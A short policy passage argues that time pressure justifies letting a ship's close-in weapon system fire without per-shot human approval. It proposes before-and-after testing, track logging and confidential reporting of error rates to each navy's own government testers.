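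The shortage of time during an attack justifies letting a CIWS that protects a crew fire without human approval of each shot, but it does not justify skipping work that a navy can do before or after the attack. A navy could test the gun on friendly chaff, verify how the ship protects vessels behind a target and record the track after every burst without taking time from a crew with a missile on the way. Some of this would cost money, and navies would have good reason not to publish the results, since an error rate could reveal a weakness to an enemy. An agreement could require navies to collect the data and show it to their own governments' testers without making it public.
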